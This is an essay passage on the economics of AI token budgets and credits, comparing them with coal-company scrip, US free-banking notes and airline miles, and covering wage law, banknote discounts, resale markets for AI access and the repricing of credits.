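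Tan (2006), in *Regulating Wages in Kind*, argues that truck, the payment of wages in goods or store credit, benefited both workers and employers. On this view, the higher prices at company stores were the cost of credit. Workers bought goods before payday, and borrowing elsewhere usually cost them at least as much. Employers could lend safely because they could deduct the debt from wages. Tan finds that truck reduced British wages by less than historians had believed, and that the evidence does not support calls to ban similar practices today.

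The West Virginia figures fit this argument. A miner paid about 4% more to buy groceries on credit at the company store, but lost 15 to 35% if he sold his scrip for cash. But the employer also decided how long miners waited for their wages, and a company that paid every week would have had much less credit to sell. Pennsylvania's lawmakers seem to have understood the connection, since they banned wages in scrip and required monthly payment in the same law. In *Godcharles v. Wigeman* (1886), the state's Supreme Court struck down the law, holding that legislators could not dictate wage contracts to legally competent workingmen. The ruling undid more than two decades of campaigning, according to *Contested Meanings of Freedom* (Phillips Sawyer, 2013).

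Scrip escaped federal currency law. In *United States v. Van Auken* (1877), the US Supreme Court held that the 1862 ban on small private notes did not cover a Michigan furnace company's 50-cent note, because the holder could demand only goods from the company's store, not money. In 1884 the Court used similar reasoning to exempt a Utah store's merchandise notes from a 10% federal tax on private notes in circulation. Coal scrip benefited from this distinction, since miners could get money for it only on payday. The restriction made scrip less useful to workers but helped keep it legal. Holders of AI credits likewise cannot demand money for them.

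The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a federal minimum wage and overtime pay. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Wage Payments Under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, employers must make these payments in cash or in a negotiable instrument payable at par, such as a cheque. They can use scrip, tokens and coupons only to keep track of work done or goods supplied within a single pay period. They can also count the goods themselves towards wages, but only at cost, without profit, and only if workers accept them voluntarily. According to FindLaw's *Payment in scrip or similar medium not authorized*, employers get no credit for scrip that workers have not spent by payday, and cannot charge workers for tokens they lose.

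Suppose an employer owes a worker $400 in minimum wages for a week and pays $300 in cash and $100 in scrip. The worker spends $70 of the scrip on goods that cost the company $60. Only the cash and the $60 cost of the goods count toward the minimum wage, so the employer still owes $40. The rule excludes the store's markup and any unspent scrip (breakage), the two ways an employer could profit from paying in its own unit.

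These protections cover only the minimum wage and overtime. Under the regulations, employers may still provide goods and services on top of an agreed wage, or deduct them from it, as long as they don't use them to avoid those two obligations. Britain repealed its own law, the Truck Acts, in 1986, over trade union objections, partly to make it easier for employers to pay manual workers by cheque or bank transfer.

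### Token budgets in practice

Token budgets for staff are much newer, and employers mostly describe them as equipment. Jensen Huang said his plan would give engineers budgets worth half of their base pay "so that they could be amplified ten X" (transcript, Nvidia 2026). On the last day of the same conference, he told the All-In podcast that he would be deeply alarmed if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use $250,000 worth of tokens, as 3DTested's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia engineers should use AI tokens* reports. He compared working without AI to designing chips with paper and pencil.

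Huang also said the budgets had become a recruiting tool in Silicon Valley, with candidates asking how many tokens came with the job. He has a commercial interest here too. Nvidia makes the chips that generate most of the world's tokens, so it gains if other employers copy the idea.

The budgets that employers have introduced are much smaller than the one Huang proposed. Under his proposal, an engineer with base pay of $300,000 would have $12,500 of tokens a month. Atlassian, an Australian software company, gives its research and development staff "AI wallets" of $500 to $2,000 a month, according to Human Resources Director's *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees* (2026). Staff can spend the money on four AI products. When the wallet is empty they have to stop, but they can ask for more. At the software company Salesforce, a November memo set budgets of $100 to $1,000 a month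 for staff in sales, customer success and services, depending on their role, and a pilot team spent less than its budget, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026).

Many employers introduced limits because staff were spending too much. Earlier in 2026, some engineers had competed to use the most tokens, which they called "tokenmaxxing". In April, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reported that engineers at Uber had already used up the company's AI budget for the year, and that some heavy users elsewhere ran up bills of more than $150,000 a month. An Nvidia vice president said his team's computing cost far more than its employees. By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping staff use, and Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard that ranked employees by AI use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026).

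A coal company had no reason to cap what miners spent at its store, because it profited from every sale. Atlassian, by contrast, pays its suppliers more when its staff use more tokens. Most employers therefore have no reason to push tokens on workers beyond what the work justifies, so they lack the main motive for issuing scrip.

The motive could return if the employer also sells the AI. Chinese technology companies come closest to this today. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all develop their own models, and *Insert token* (Chang, 2026) describes tokens there as a new kind of corporate allowance that staff are expected to use to prove they are good with AI. One ByteDance employee said he used almost a billion tokens a month and was still nowhere near the top of his department's rankings. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, a billion tokens would cost an outside customer $400 if they were all cached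 input and $8,000 if they were all new input, while ByteDance pays only for the computing.

An AI company could offer its staff token budgets that look generous but cost it little. At Anthropic's rate of 15 cents of computing per dollar of revenue, a $150,000 budget would cost $22,500 to provide, as long as the company had spare computing capacity. Timberlake's coal company had a similar advantage when it issued a 25-cent token that cost it 3 cents, but it still had to supply 25 cents' worth of groceries when the miner spent the token. An AI company's costs stay low even after the worker has used the whole budget.

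### Osorio's four levels

Whether a token budget resembles scrip depends largely on what the worker can do with it. José M. Osorio uses this test to decide how Mexican law should treat token budgets. Legal Theory Blog's *Osorio on AI Token Budgets for Workers* (2026) summarizes his four-level scale.

| Level | What the worker can do with the tokens | Legal treatment in Mexico, according to Osorio |
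|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use them only for work | A work tool, which is not part of salary |
| 2 | Use them for personal purposes as well | A benefit in kind, which is part of salary and taxable income |
| 3 | Spend them with several providers | Similar to a grocery voucher, but probably without the favourable rules that apply to vouchers |
| 4 | Transfer them to others and pay with them | Possibly a "virtual asset" under Mexico's Fintech Law, if the budget is not in a currency |

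At level 1 the comparison with scrip mostly fails. Scrip was an advance on a miner's own wages, and he used it to feed his family. An engineer who can use tokens only for the employer's work has nothing to take home. Salesforce's and Atlassian's budgets appear to belong at this level. Atlassian's wallets cover four products, but these are all work tools, and the scale depends on what staff can use the wallets for. US wage rules similarly class "tools of the trade", including miners' explosives and lamps, as mainly for the employer's benefit, so an employer can't count their cost towards the minimum wage.

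In 1913, miners had to buy the black powder they used at work from the company, so part of the cost of production fell on them. The same could happen with AI if employers set token budgets too low while judging staff on how much AI they use. An employee whose budget ran out mid-month might be tempted to buy more tokens with their own money. Meta already bases performance reviews partly on AI use, according to Landymore.

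An employer could also offer a larger work budget in place of some pay. Suppose an engineer has two job offers, one with a salary of $300,000 and $150,000 of tokens, and the other with a salary of $330,000 and $50,000 of tokens. If the tokens are only for work, the first job pays $30,000 less. The engineer might still prefer it, because more computing could help them do better work and earn more later, just as a scientist might accept less money to work in a better laboratory. That is a reasonable trade for someone who understands it, but a recruiter who adds the salary and tokens together and advertises a $450,000 package makes the first job sound better paid than it is.

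The resemblance is much closer at level 2. A worker who can use the tokens at home has received something of personal value, but the employer has chosen where the tokens can be spent. Suppose the allowance is worth $6,000 a year and the worker would otherwise have spent $1,200 on AI. If the tax authorities count the full $6,000 as income and tax it at 30%, the worker owes $1,800 on something they would have paid $1,200 for, and would be better off without it. Scrip at least bought food, which every miner needed, whereas the new corporate currency, as Chang puts it, "cannot buy a coffee or pay rent".

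At level 3, the worker can choose among providers, which removes one of the miner's problems. If one provider raises its prices or its models fall behind, the worker can spend the balance elsewhere, as a miner could when there was an independent store nearby. But the balance still buys only AI. For the worker in the example, who wants $1,200 of AI a year, a $6,000 balance is worth far less than $6,000 in cash, however many companies accept it.

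Level 4 looks most like the scrip that West Virginia's saloons bought. Workers could sell tokens they didn't need, though probably for less than face value. At the discounts of 1908, $1,000 of tokens would bring $650 to $850. Employers can't build such a scheme from ordinary OpenAI or Anthropic credits, but they could with a tradable compute token such as Venice's DIEM. The option to resell makes the tokens more valuable to workers, and makes it easier for an employer to argue that they are as good as cash.

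Osorio rejects that argument at every level. The Mexican constitution requires wages in legal tender, so an employer can add tokens to a salary but cannot replace any of the salary with tokens. US federal rules protect only the minimum wage and overtime, so an employer could probably pay an engineer part of a $300,000 salary in tokens without breaking them. State law may be stricter. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, bars employers from paying wages in scrip, coupons or anything else that workers can redeem only in merchandise. A court would still have to decide whether computing counts as merchandise.

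## Redemption and discounts: the notes of the free-banking era

American banknotes of the mid-nineteenth century were promises to pay gold or silver coin on demand. They travelled much further than the scrip that West Virginia saloon keepers bought at a discount and could spend at a nearby store, and people often had to decide how much to give for a note from a bank in another state. Brokers published price lists for these notes, so many of the discounts are on record.

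### How a banknote worked

Before 1837, anyone who wanted to open a bank had to persuade a state legislature to pass a special act. Michigan replaced this with a general law in 1837, and 17 other states had followed by 1860, according to Rolnick and Weber (1983), in *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era*. "Free" banking meant that anyone with a minimum amount of capital could open a bank. The laws still controlled how the bank issued money:

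1. The bank bought approved bonds, usually those of state governments, and deposited them with a state official.
2. It could then issue notes up to the value of the bonds. If that value fell, it had to add bonds or withdraw notes.
3. It lent or spent the notes, and people used them as money.
4. Anyone holding a note could exchange it for coin at full value, either at the bank's own counter or at an agent bank in a financial centre.
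5. Anywhere else, a bank or broker might buy the note for less than its face value and send it home for redemption.
6. If the bank refused to pay even one holder, the state closed it, sold the bonds and shared the proceeds among the noteholders.

A bank that deposited $100,000 of 6% bonds collected $6,000 a year in interest and paid none to its noteholders. It was entitled to that interest only while it remained solvent (Rockoff 1974, *The Free Banking Era*).

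Noteholders were at risk when a state valued the bonds backing the notes above their market price. If a state accepted bonds at face value when they traded at 80 cents on the dollar, a banker could buy $100,000 of bonds for $80,000, issue $100,000 of notes, spend them and disappear with a profit of $20,000. When the state sold the bonds, noteholders would get back about 80 cents on the dollar. Rockoff blamed rules of this kind for the "wildcat" banks of legend, which supposedly put their redemption offices where only wildcats lived.

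### The price of a $10 note

A buyer who planned to redeem a note had to allow for two things. The bank might fail first, and collecting the coin cost money. A simple rule combines them:

value = face × (1 − chance of failure × share lost) − cost of redeeming

Take a $10 note from a bank with a 2% chance of failing before the note gets back to it. If it fails, holders will lose 40% of their money, and sending the note home costs 10 cents. The note is worth

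$10 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.40) − $0.10 = $9.82

The discount on the $10 note is 18 cents, or 1.8%. The risk that the bank fails accounts for 8 cents, and the cost of redeeming the note accounts for the other 10. Few individuals could redeem a single note at that cost, but a broker who spent $10 to return $1,000 of the notes could.

A note's price alone does not show why it trades below face value. A $10 note from a perfectly safe bank would be worth $9.70 if returning it for redemption cost 30 cents. A $10 note from a nearby bank would also be worth $9.70 if the bank had a 5% chance of failing and noteholders would lose 60% in a failure. Traders needed to know which bank had issued a note, because only the risky bank's discount could grow overnight.

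The holder's risk of being caught by a bank failure also depended on how long they kept the note. Someone who spent it the next morning took much less risk than someone who kept it for two years.

### What noteholders lost

For a long time, historians described free banking as a disaster. Rolnick and Weber used state auditors' reports to trace individual banks in four states. They chose New York for its reputation for stability, Minnesota for its reputation for wildcat banking, and Wisconsin and Indiana because each had good and bad periods. They counted a bank as a failure only if it closed and paid noteholders less than par.

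| State | Free banks | Closed by 1863 | Failed to pay noteholders in full | Loss per dollar of notes at failed banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 449 | 160 (36%) | 34 (8%) | 26 cents |
| Wisconsin | 140 | 79 (56%) | 37 (26%) | 24 cents |
| Indiana | 104 | 89 (86%) | 24 (31%) | 11 to 15 cents |
| Minnesota | 16 | 11 (69%) | 9 (56%) | 71 cents |
| All four | 709 | 339 (48%) | 104 (15%) | |

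The failure percentages cover the 678 banks whose final payments Rolnick and Weber could trace. Almost half of the free banks closed, but fewer than a third of those that closed caused their noteholders any loss. Few fit the legend of the short-lived wildcat bank either. In the three larger states, only 14% lasted less than a year.

Rolnick and Weber estimate total losses in the four states at about $1.6 million, within a range of $1.4 million to $2.1 million. New York's share was $597,000 over 25 years, when free-bank notes in circulation averaged about $17 million. That is a loss of roughly 0.14% a year.

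They also estimated the first part of the pricing rule directly, by calculating what a randomly chosen dollar of notes would eventually pay if held until 1863. In New York the expected payment was never below 99 cents. It fell to 92 cents in Indiana in 1853, 88 cents in Wisconsin in 1861 and 46 cents in Minnesota in 1859. The expected loss on a $10 Wisconsin note in 1861 was therefore $1.18, almost twelve times the 10-cent redemption cost in the example.

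These figures rely on hindsight. All of Wisconsin's failures came in 1860 and 1861, so a Wisconsin farmer who spent his notes within a week in 1857 had little to fear. The figures also leave out losses to depositors, and the delay and trouble noteholders faced in claiming their money from the state. Michigan, which had perhaps the worst reputation, is missing because a fire destroyed its records. One surviving report from 1839 covers more than 20 Michigan banks in liquidation, and the commissioners who wrote it were confident that all but two could pay their noteholders. Rolnick and Weber take this as a sign that losses there were also smaller than people believed, although the commissioners were predicting repayment before it had happened.

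### Whether discounts followed the rule

In *Were U.S. State Banknotes Priced as Securities?* (2005), Warren Weber tested whether people priced notes like bonds or other securities. He used the discounts quoted in brokers' price lists in New York, Philadelphia, Cincinnati and Cleveland before 1860. If people priced notes this way, a note's price should equal what they expected to collect from it, minus the cost of collecting.

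Notes sold for more while the issuing bank was redeeming them in coin than when it had stopped. Prices generally reflected the cost of redemption, but only loosely, and some notes from distant banks traded at full value. An earlier version of Weber's paper concluded outright that the market did not price notes like securities.

One likely reason is that not everyone wanted to redeem their notes. A Cincinnati merchant who owed money in Philadelphia could pay the debt there with a Philadelphia note at face value, with no redemption cost, so the note was worth the full $10 to him. The rule therefore gives the price for someone who only wants to redeem the note, and a buyer with another use for it may pay more.

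The Philadelphia quotations form the longest of these series. Gary Gorton, an economist at Yale, and Weber compiled the discounts quoted there from 1832 to 1858. *A brief history of bank notes in the United States* (Carlson 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, charts some of them. Discounts on different states' notes were fairly close together in calm years but moved apart during financial crises. In a crisis, they rose little for notes from states with better collateral and stricter rules, such as New York, and a great deal for notes from states such as Michigan. The rule predicts this, because a crisis raises the chance of failure and lowers the price of the bonds but leaves the cost of sending a note home about the same. The series ends before the Wisconsin failures, one of the worst episodes.

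A note could lose most of its value quickly. Earlier in 1856, people in Tennessee had used the Bank of East Tennessee's notes as ordinary money. In December, after a run on the bank, New York brokers were discounting them by 75%.

### The dispute over private notes

Gorton and Jeffery Zhang, a law professor, argue in *May a Thousand Stablecoins Bloom* (2025) that varying discounts made free-banking notes poor money, and they extend their criticism of private money to stablecoins. A shopkeeper offered a $10 note had to find out whether it was worth $10, $9.82 or $2.50, which took time even when the note turned out to be good. Gorton calls the ideal "no questions asked" money, which people accept at face value without checking who issued it. In a related paper with Chase Ross and Sharon Ross, he argues that private notes have never met that standard anywhere without government backing.

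George Selgin, replying in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the US evidence cannot support such a general claim. Most US banks were "unit banks", which the law prevented from opening branches. Holders could therefore redeem a note in only one or two places, and its discount grew the further it travelled. A bank with branches across the country would have redeemed its notes at any of them.

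Selgin's best examples come from places where private notes did circulate at par:

- Scottish banks had branches throughout the country, and their notes passed at full value by 1776.
- In Sweden, private banks agreed to accept one another's notes at par from 1846 and set up central clearing about ten years later. The state's own bank joined them in 1869. None of the private banks ever failed to redeem its notes in full.
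- In New England, where most banks had no branches, Boston's Suffolk Bank organised a central redemption system in the 1820s, which kept the region's notes at par until 1858.

Par clearing is the mechanism behind the Swedish and New England cases. Suppose Bank A has taken in $5,000 of Bank B's notes, and Bank B has taken in $4,000 of Bank A's. They swap the notes, and Bank B pays the remaining $1,000 in coin. Each bank can safely give its customers full value for the other's notes because it will get its money back within days. In the Suffolk system, a note typically returned to the bank that issued it in less than two weeks.

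Selgin also thinks that discounts were minor by the end of the free-banking era. In another Cato Institute essay, he estimates that someone who bought every "bankable" state note at face value in October 1863 and sold them all to a broker in New York or Chicago would have lost less than 1%. Bankable notes were those that local banks would accept, and ordinary people could avoid trouble by refusing any others.

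That estimate leaves out the notes that banks refused, which were the ones at serious risk of failure. It is also for 1863, two years after the Wisconsin failures had removed many weak banks. It is good evidence that distance had become a small problem by then, but weak evidence about what it was like to hold a doubtful note in 1856. Selgin has the better case on the more general question, since one counterexample refutes "never" and he has at least two. But people in Scotland and Sweden could accept notes without asking questions because somebody nearby would always pay coin for them. Both sides agree that a private unit holds its value when redemption is cheap and certain, but they disagree about whether banks will arrange this themselves.

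### How notes reached par

From 1863, Congress let banks take out national charters and issue notes backed by US Treasury bonds, which the banks had to leave with the Treasury. A 10% tax on the older state banknotes took effect in 1866 and drove them out of use.

Treasury bonds almost eliminated the risk of loss on national banknotes, but some notes still traded below par. Until 1874, a holder could redeem a note only at the bank that issued it or at an agent bank in a major city, and New York's financial firms paid less than par for notes from remote banks, though the general public seems to have used them at full value. In 1874 the Treasury began to redeem the notes at any of its regional offices, known as sub-Treasuries. Each bank had to keep a fund there equal to 5% of its notes in circulation. The Treasury paid holders out of the fund, returned the notes to the bank and collected coin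 to refill the fund. After that, according to Carlson, all national banknotes traded at par.

The Treasury bonds cut the chance of loss to about zero, which under the rule would raise the $10 note in the example from $9.82 to $9.90. Redemption at any sub-Treasury removed the remaining 10-cent discount. The bonds alone had not brought every note to par in a decade, so cheap redemption seems to have been necessary too.

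National banknotes kept their value even in banking panics. When banks stopped paying out deposits, people sold their claims on the frozen accounts at a discount, but newspaper reports show no sign of a discount on the notes. The same banks owed both, but Treasury bonds backed the notes, while only the banks' own loans and reserves backed the deposits.

Canada's Bank Act of 1890 required each bank to set up redemption agencies in seven cities from Halifax to Victoria. If a bank suspended payment, its notes earned interest from that day until it made arrangements to redeem them. At 6%, a bank with $100,000 of notes outstanding would owe an extra $1,500 for every three months of delay, so whoever was winding it up had a reason to act quickly. The interest also gave people less reason to reject a suspended bank's notes.

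Carlson credits these rules with bringing Canadian notes to par, but Selgin disputes this. By 1890 most Canadian banks had branches in all the leading cities, and only slight discounts remained. In December 1888 one banker had circulated a plan to remove those discounts, and within a year most banks had agreed to redeem one another's notes. The timing supports Selgin on the redemption agencies. The law probably helped mainly by binding any bank that would otherwise have stayed out.

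Redemption also limited how many notes banks issued. Carlson cites a study by Sergio Correia, which found that national banks facing a higher chance of costly redemptions tended to issue fewer. The same forces affect stablecoins today. Carlson also describes research showing that USDC, which many firms are authorised to redeem, strays from its $1 price less often than USDT, which few are authorised to redeem.

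### Applying the rule to AI credits

A free bank had to give coin to anyone who presented its note, whereas an AI provider gives service to the account holder and almost never pays cash. OpenAI may consider exceptions for a verified billing error, confirmed unauthorised use, a confirmed service failure or the mistaken restriction of an account, but it does not list leftover credits as a reason.

For a customer who wants the service, redemption costs almost nothing, since it takes only a request over the API. A prepaid credit is then worth nearly its full face value, like the Philadelphia note to the merchant with a debt in Philadelphia. Credits that the customer will never use are worth nothing to them, however sound the provider is. The rule becomes

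value to the holder = face × share used before expiry × (1 − chance of failure × share lost)

Take the earlier customer who buys $10,000 of credits and uses only $9,200. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the provider fails at the start, and that the customer would then lose everything, since no bonds back the credits. They are worth

$10,000 × 0.92 × (1 − 0.02 × 1) = $9,016

Overbuying costs this customer $800, and the risk of failure costs another $184. Banknote holders lost almost nothing by having too many notes, because they could exchange the extra ones for coin.

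Redemption also set a floor under the price of notes. If a sound bank's $10 note sold for $9, a broker could buy it, spend 10 cents sending it to the bank for redemption, and make 90 cents. Other brokers would bid the price up until the profit had almost disappeared. Nobody can do this with AI credits. If $10 of OpenAI credit sold for $5, the buyer could not redeem it with OpenAI for $10 in cash, and OpenAI's terms forbid the sale.

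Par clearing would fail for the same reason. A Swedish bank that accepted a rival's note could redeem it for coin. If Anthropic accepted OpenAI credits, it would give up its own computing for OpenAI's, which it could not resell.

### What unused credits sell for

People sell them anyway, and much of the supply probably starts as promotional credit. *美AI巨头为抢客户大打价格战* (凤凰网科技, July 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, described AI companies competing for start-ups by offering free computing. Some founders had offers from several companies totaling more than $3 million in cloud and AI credits, and Google Cloud alone offered some start-ups up to $500,000. A small company that cannot use all of its credits before they expire is strongly tempted to sell the rest.

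Matt Lenhard, who writes for the security company Vectoral, looked into offers that a friend and other founders were getting. In *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (2026), he reports finding a marketplace that listed credits for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and brokers who offered access to OpenAI and Claude models at 40 to 50% off. One broker told him that his account could spend $100,000 a day. His earlier post, *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026), covers "relays", services that pass customers' requests to American models through accounts the relay controls. Relays sell mostly to users in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services.

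| What is on sale | Asking price per $1 of usage at official prices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unused credits on a marketplace | 20 to 70 cents | Lenhard |
| Access through brokers who contact founders | 50 to 60 cents | Lenhard |
| A relay agent's standard offer in China | 30 cents | 元变量's *5毛钱“畅用”1亿额度，揭秘token灰产惊人内幕* (2026) |
| Typical prices at the ten cheapest of 49 relays | 2 to 6 cents | Lenhard |

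The cheapest package he mentions was $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or roughly $60.

These are asking prices, and nobody has published a record of completed sales. Lenhard listed $200,000 of OpenAI credits and $10,000 of Anthropic credits on the marketplace, and both listings were awaiting approval when he wrote, so some other listings may be equally speculative. His company also works on the problem he describes. He guesses that the sites and forums he looked at offer tens of millions of credits. Even at a dollar each, that would be less than 1% of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. The Chinese trade may be much larger. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building were selling access to Claude.

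### What the discounts measure

The discount on a free-banking note mostly reflected how sound the bank was and how far away it was. The prices in the table give very little evidence of how sound OpenAI or Anthropic is. In mid-2026, Claude access was on sale for about 2 to 60 cents on the dollar, and one company's chance of failure cannot explain such different prices.

The seller's costs explain more. A start-up about to lose credits it received free gains by selling them at any price. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by the login-software company Okta, found resellers who relied on sign-up bonuses and start-up discounts, including one that hoarded $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud service. The 元变量 report on the Chinese trade, which centres on a former loan broker who now sells AI access, also describes volume discounts and local subsidies for makers of short AI-generated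 dramas. Some resellers registered drama companies to collect the subsidies. Stolen or fraudulent payment may account for some of the lowest prices.

The buyer's risks lower resale prices further. Someone who bought a miner's scrip held it once he had paid, but a buyer of resold credits usually has to rely on an account that the seller controls and the provider can close without a refund. Suppose a buyer pays for $1,000 of credits and estimates a 40% chance that the provider will close the account with, on average, half the balance unspent. By the same rule, the credits are worth $1,000 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.50) = $800, before any allowance for trouble or for the seller's honesty. This risk comes from using the seller's account and would exist even if the provider were perfectly safe.

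Buyers may also get something worse than they paid for. Some sellers of "official" access give the same key to many customers, who compete for its limits and may find it blocked without warning, according to 元变量. Others substitute a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) is the first systematic audit of these unofficial services, or shadow APIs. It identified 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers, then compared three with the official versions on usefulness, safety and tests of which model was answering. The three often behaved differently, and some connections showed signs of a different model from the one advertised. Three services are too small a sample to show how common substitution is.

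Substitution makes the discounts look larger than they are. If a relay charges $30 for $100 of usage but sends half of the requests to a model that costs a tenth as much, the buyer receives $50 of the real service and $5 of the cheaper one. That is $55 of service for $30, a discount of 45% rather than the advertised 70%. A nineteenth-century shopkeeper could compare a suspicious note with a genuine one, but most relay customers never see the official answer to the same question.

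Relays also create risk by issuing their own credits. Customers usually prepay into a balance, which the relay draws down as they use models. Tech星球's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, another Chinese business report, lists the float on these balances among the operators' sources of profit and says that some operators have vanished with the money. This is closer to wildcat banking than anything OpenAI or Anthropic does, and relay customers lack even the bonds that backed free-bank notes. They may also have little legal recourse. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes the resale of US models into China as illegal.

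A discount in a legal market would be more informative. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user's *Feature Request* proposed letting verified accounts transfer credits and trade them on an internal market, partly because the prices would help OpenAI forecast demand. Something similar already happens with hardware. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some start-ups are quietly using brokers to pass on rented servers they no longer need. Credit buyers who didn't fear a ban would probably pay close to the official price, and the remaining discount would show how many credits customers had overbought and how much they trusted the provider. But OpenAI would lose breakage and any sales to people who bought second-hand.

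## Who decides what a credit buys: loyalty points and repricing

A $10 banknote was a claim to $10 in coin, and the issuing bank could not reduce that claim to $8. An AI provider sets the price of its own service, so it can change what a credit buys while the customer is holding it. Airlines have had the same power over frequent-flyer miles since the programmes began around 1980, and they have used it repeatedly.

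### How an airline sets the value of a mile

An airline does not promise that a mile is worth any particular amount. It decides how many miles to issue and how many to charge for each flight, and the charge determines what a mile is worth:

value of a mile = cash price of the ticket ÷ miles charged for it

If an airline charges 12,500 miles for a $150 ticket, a mile is worth 1.2 cents. If it raises the charge to 15,000 miles, a mile is worth 1 cent. A traveller with 50,000 miles could claim four of these flights before the change but only three after it, even though her balance is the same.

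Airlines used to publish award charts, which fixed the price in miles for each kind of trip. *Staying on Point* (Martone, 2025) reports that in the early 2010s American Airlines charged 12,500 miles for its cheapest one-way economy award from New York to San Francisco, and 25,000 for first class. Members knew how many miles they needed, but the airline could still limit award seats and often offered none on the busiest dates. From the mid-2010s airlines moved to dynamic pricing, in which the price in miles rises and falls with the cash fare. Members can now book almost any seat with miles, but they no longer have charts to compare from year to year.

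Martone cites the consultancy IdeaWorks for the change in the average price of an economy award between 2019 and 2025. The last two columns below are based on that change.

| Airline | Change in average price in miles | Cost in 2025 of an award that cost 10,000 miles in 2019 | Change in the flights a mile buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | +153% | 25,300 | −60% |
| Delta | +26% | 12,600 | −21% |
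| American | −21% | 7,900 | +27% |

US consumer prices also rose by 26% over the period, so Delta's miles did no worse than uninvested cash. Southwest's points lost about half their value relative to cash, but its award prices had started unusually low, and Martone notes that the airline could raise them and still have the cheapest awards in the industry. If cash fares rose as well, part of each increase in award prices reflects more expensive tickets rather than less valuable miles. American's figure shows that an issuer with full discretion sometimes uses it in the customer's favour.

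The airlines' discretion over award prices is worth a lot of money because they sell miles as well as giving them away. About three-quarters of new miles now come from spending on airline credit cards, and the banks that issue the cards pay the airlines for those miles. Delta's partnership with American Express brought in more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Airline Competition* (2026), a report by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. An airline that raises its award prices after selling the miles keeps the money and provides less in return.

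### What regulators did about devaluation

In September 2024 Pete Buttigieg, then the US transportation secretary, ordered American, Delta, Southwest and United to hand over details of their loyalty programmes (U.S. Department of Transportation, *USDOT Seeks to Protect Consumers' Airline Rewards*, 2024). United had raised the number of miles needed for a free flight the previous year (The Regulatory Review, *U.S. Transportation Department Investigates Frequent Flyer Programs*). Buttigieg said many Americans thought of their points as savings, although they were "controlled by a company that can unilaterally change their value". The airlines had to describe every change they had made in the past six years and its effect on points members already held. They also had to state the average dollar value of a point and the price they charged for one.

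The inquiry does not appear to have led to published findings or a new rule. Martone, writing after the change of administration, thought the Trump administration was unlikely to introduce consumer protections of this kind. In June 2026 the department closed a separate Buttigieg-era investigation, into Delta's mass cancellations of July 2024, without seeking penalties, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026). That decision is consistent with Martone's expectation, though it does not settle the rewards inquiry.

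Airlines also have unusually strong legal protection. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stops states from regulating fares, routes and services. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members sued over changes that reduced the value of miles they had already earned. The Supreme Court held that the Act barred their claim under Illinois consumer law but allowed them to sue for breach of contract. That right is of little use when the contract lets the airline change its award prices, and lower courts have upheld such clauses. In *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), the Court also ruled out most claims that an airline acted in bad faith, reasoning that members who felt mistreated could join a rival's programme.

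The Transportation Department can still ban "unfair or deceptive" practices. Martone argues that this power does not cover devaluation, because forbidding an airline to raise its award prices would amount to setting fares, which the Act leaves to the market. He proposes that the department police misleading advertising of awards instead. A precedent he cites seems to count against him. A federal appeals court let the department stop airlines from raising fees after a customer had bought a ticket, and a member who has earned miles at one set of award prices is in a similar position. The airlines' best reply is that a ticket is for a particular flight, whereas the member accepted miles under terms that allowed their value to change.

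The *Protect Your Points Act of 2026* (Congressional Record, 2026), introduced by Senator Dick Durbin in March 2026, would settle the question by statute. Airlines would have to give a year's notice before any devaluation, publish the value of a point, let members transfer points for free and stop setting expiry dates. The traveller with 50,000 miles would have a year to book her four flights. The bill counts any cut in a point's dollar value as a devaluation, which matters because dynamic pricing constantly changes the number of miles a flight requires. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

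Unlike airlines, AI providers have no deregulation act to shield them from state consumer law. But their terms resemble the airlines', and a customer who has agreed that prices may change would have the same difficulty bringing a contract claim.

### Dollars, requests and abstract credits

How easily an issuer can reprice a credit depends on what the credit measures. API balances at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are held in dollars, and what they buy depends on the published price per model token. Other companies sell a number of requests or messages, regardless of how much work each one takes. A third group sells abstract credits and publishes a table of how many credits each task uses.

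*The Double Conversion Problem in Credit-Based AI Pricing Models*, an essay in the pricing newsletter The Pricing Conundrum, explains why the third kind is hardest to follow. Customers convert dollars into credits when they buy, at a rate that the seller advertises and seldom changes. They then convert credits into work at a second rate, which varies by task, often appears only in the support pages, and can change while the advertised price stays the same.

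The units differ in what happens to them when the price of a model token halves, or when a new model splits the same text into 20% more tokens.

| Unit | Token price halves | Model counts 20% more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar balance | Buys twice as much | Buys 17% less |
| Fixed number of requests | Buys the same | Buys the same |
| Abstract credits | Depends on whether the issuer changes its table | Depends on whether the issuer changes its table |

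A credit that buys a fixed number of requests looks safest for the customer, but it leaves the provider with the risk that requests will grow. Windsurf, a coding assistant, used to charge one credit per prompt, so a two-word question cost as much as an hour of autonomous coding. In March 2026 it replaced credits with daily and weekly usage allowances. Its rival GitHub Copilot also charged flat units until June 2026, when it switched to one-cent credits and began charging according to the cost of the work. A coding session that used $4 of computing might have taken one unit under the old system, and now takes 400 credits. GitHub announced the change openly, but heavy users get less work for the same monthly price. Both companies gave up the fixed unit as their customers' requests kept growing.

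### How the price of a task changes

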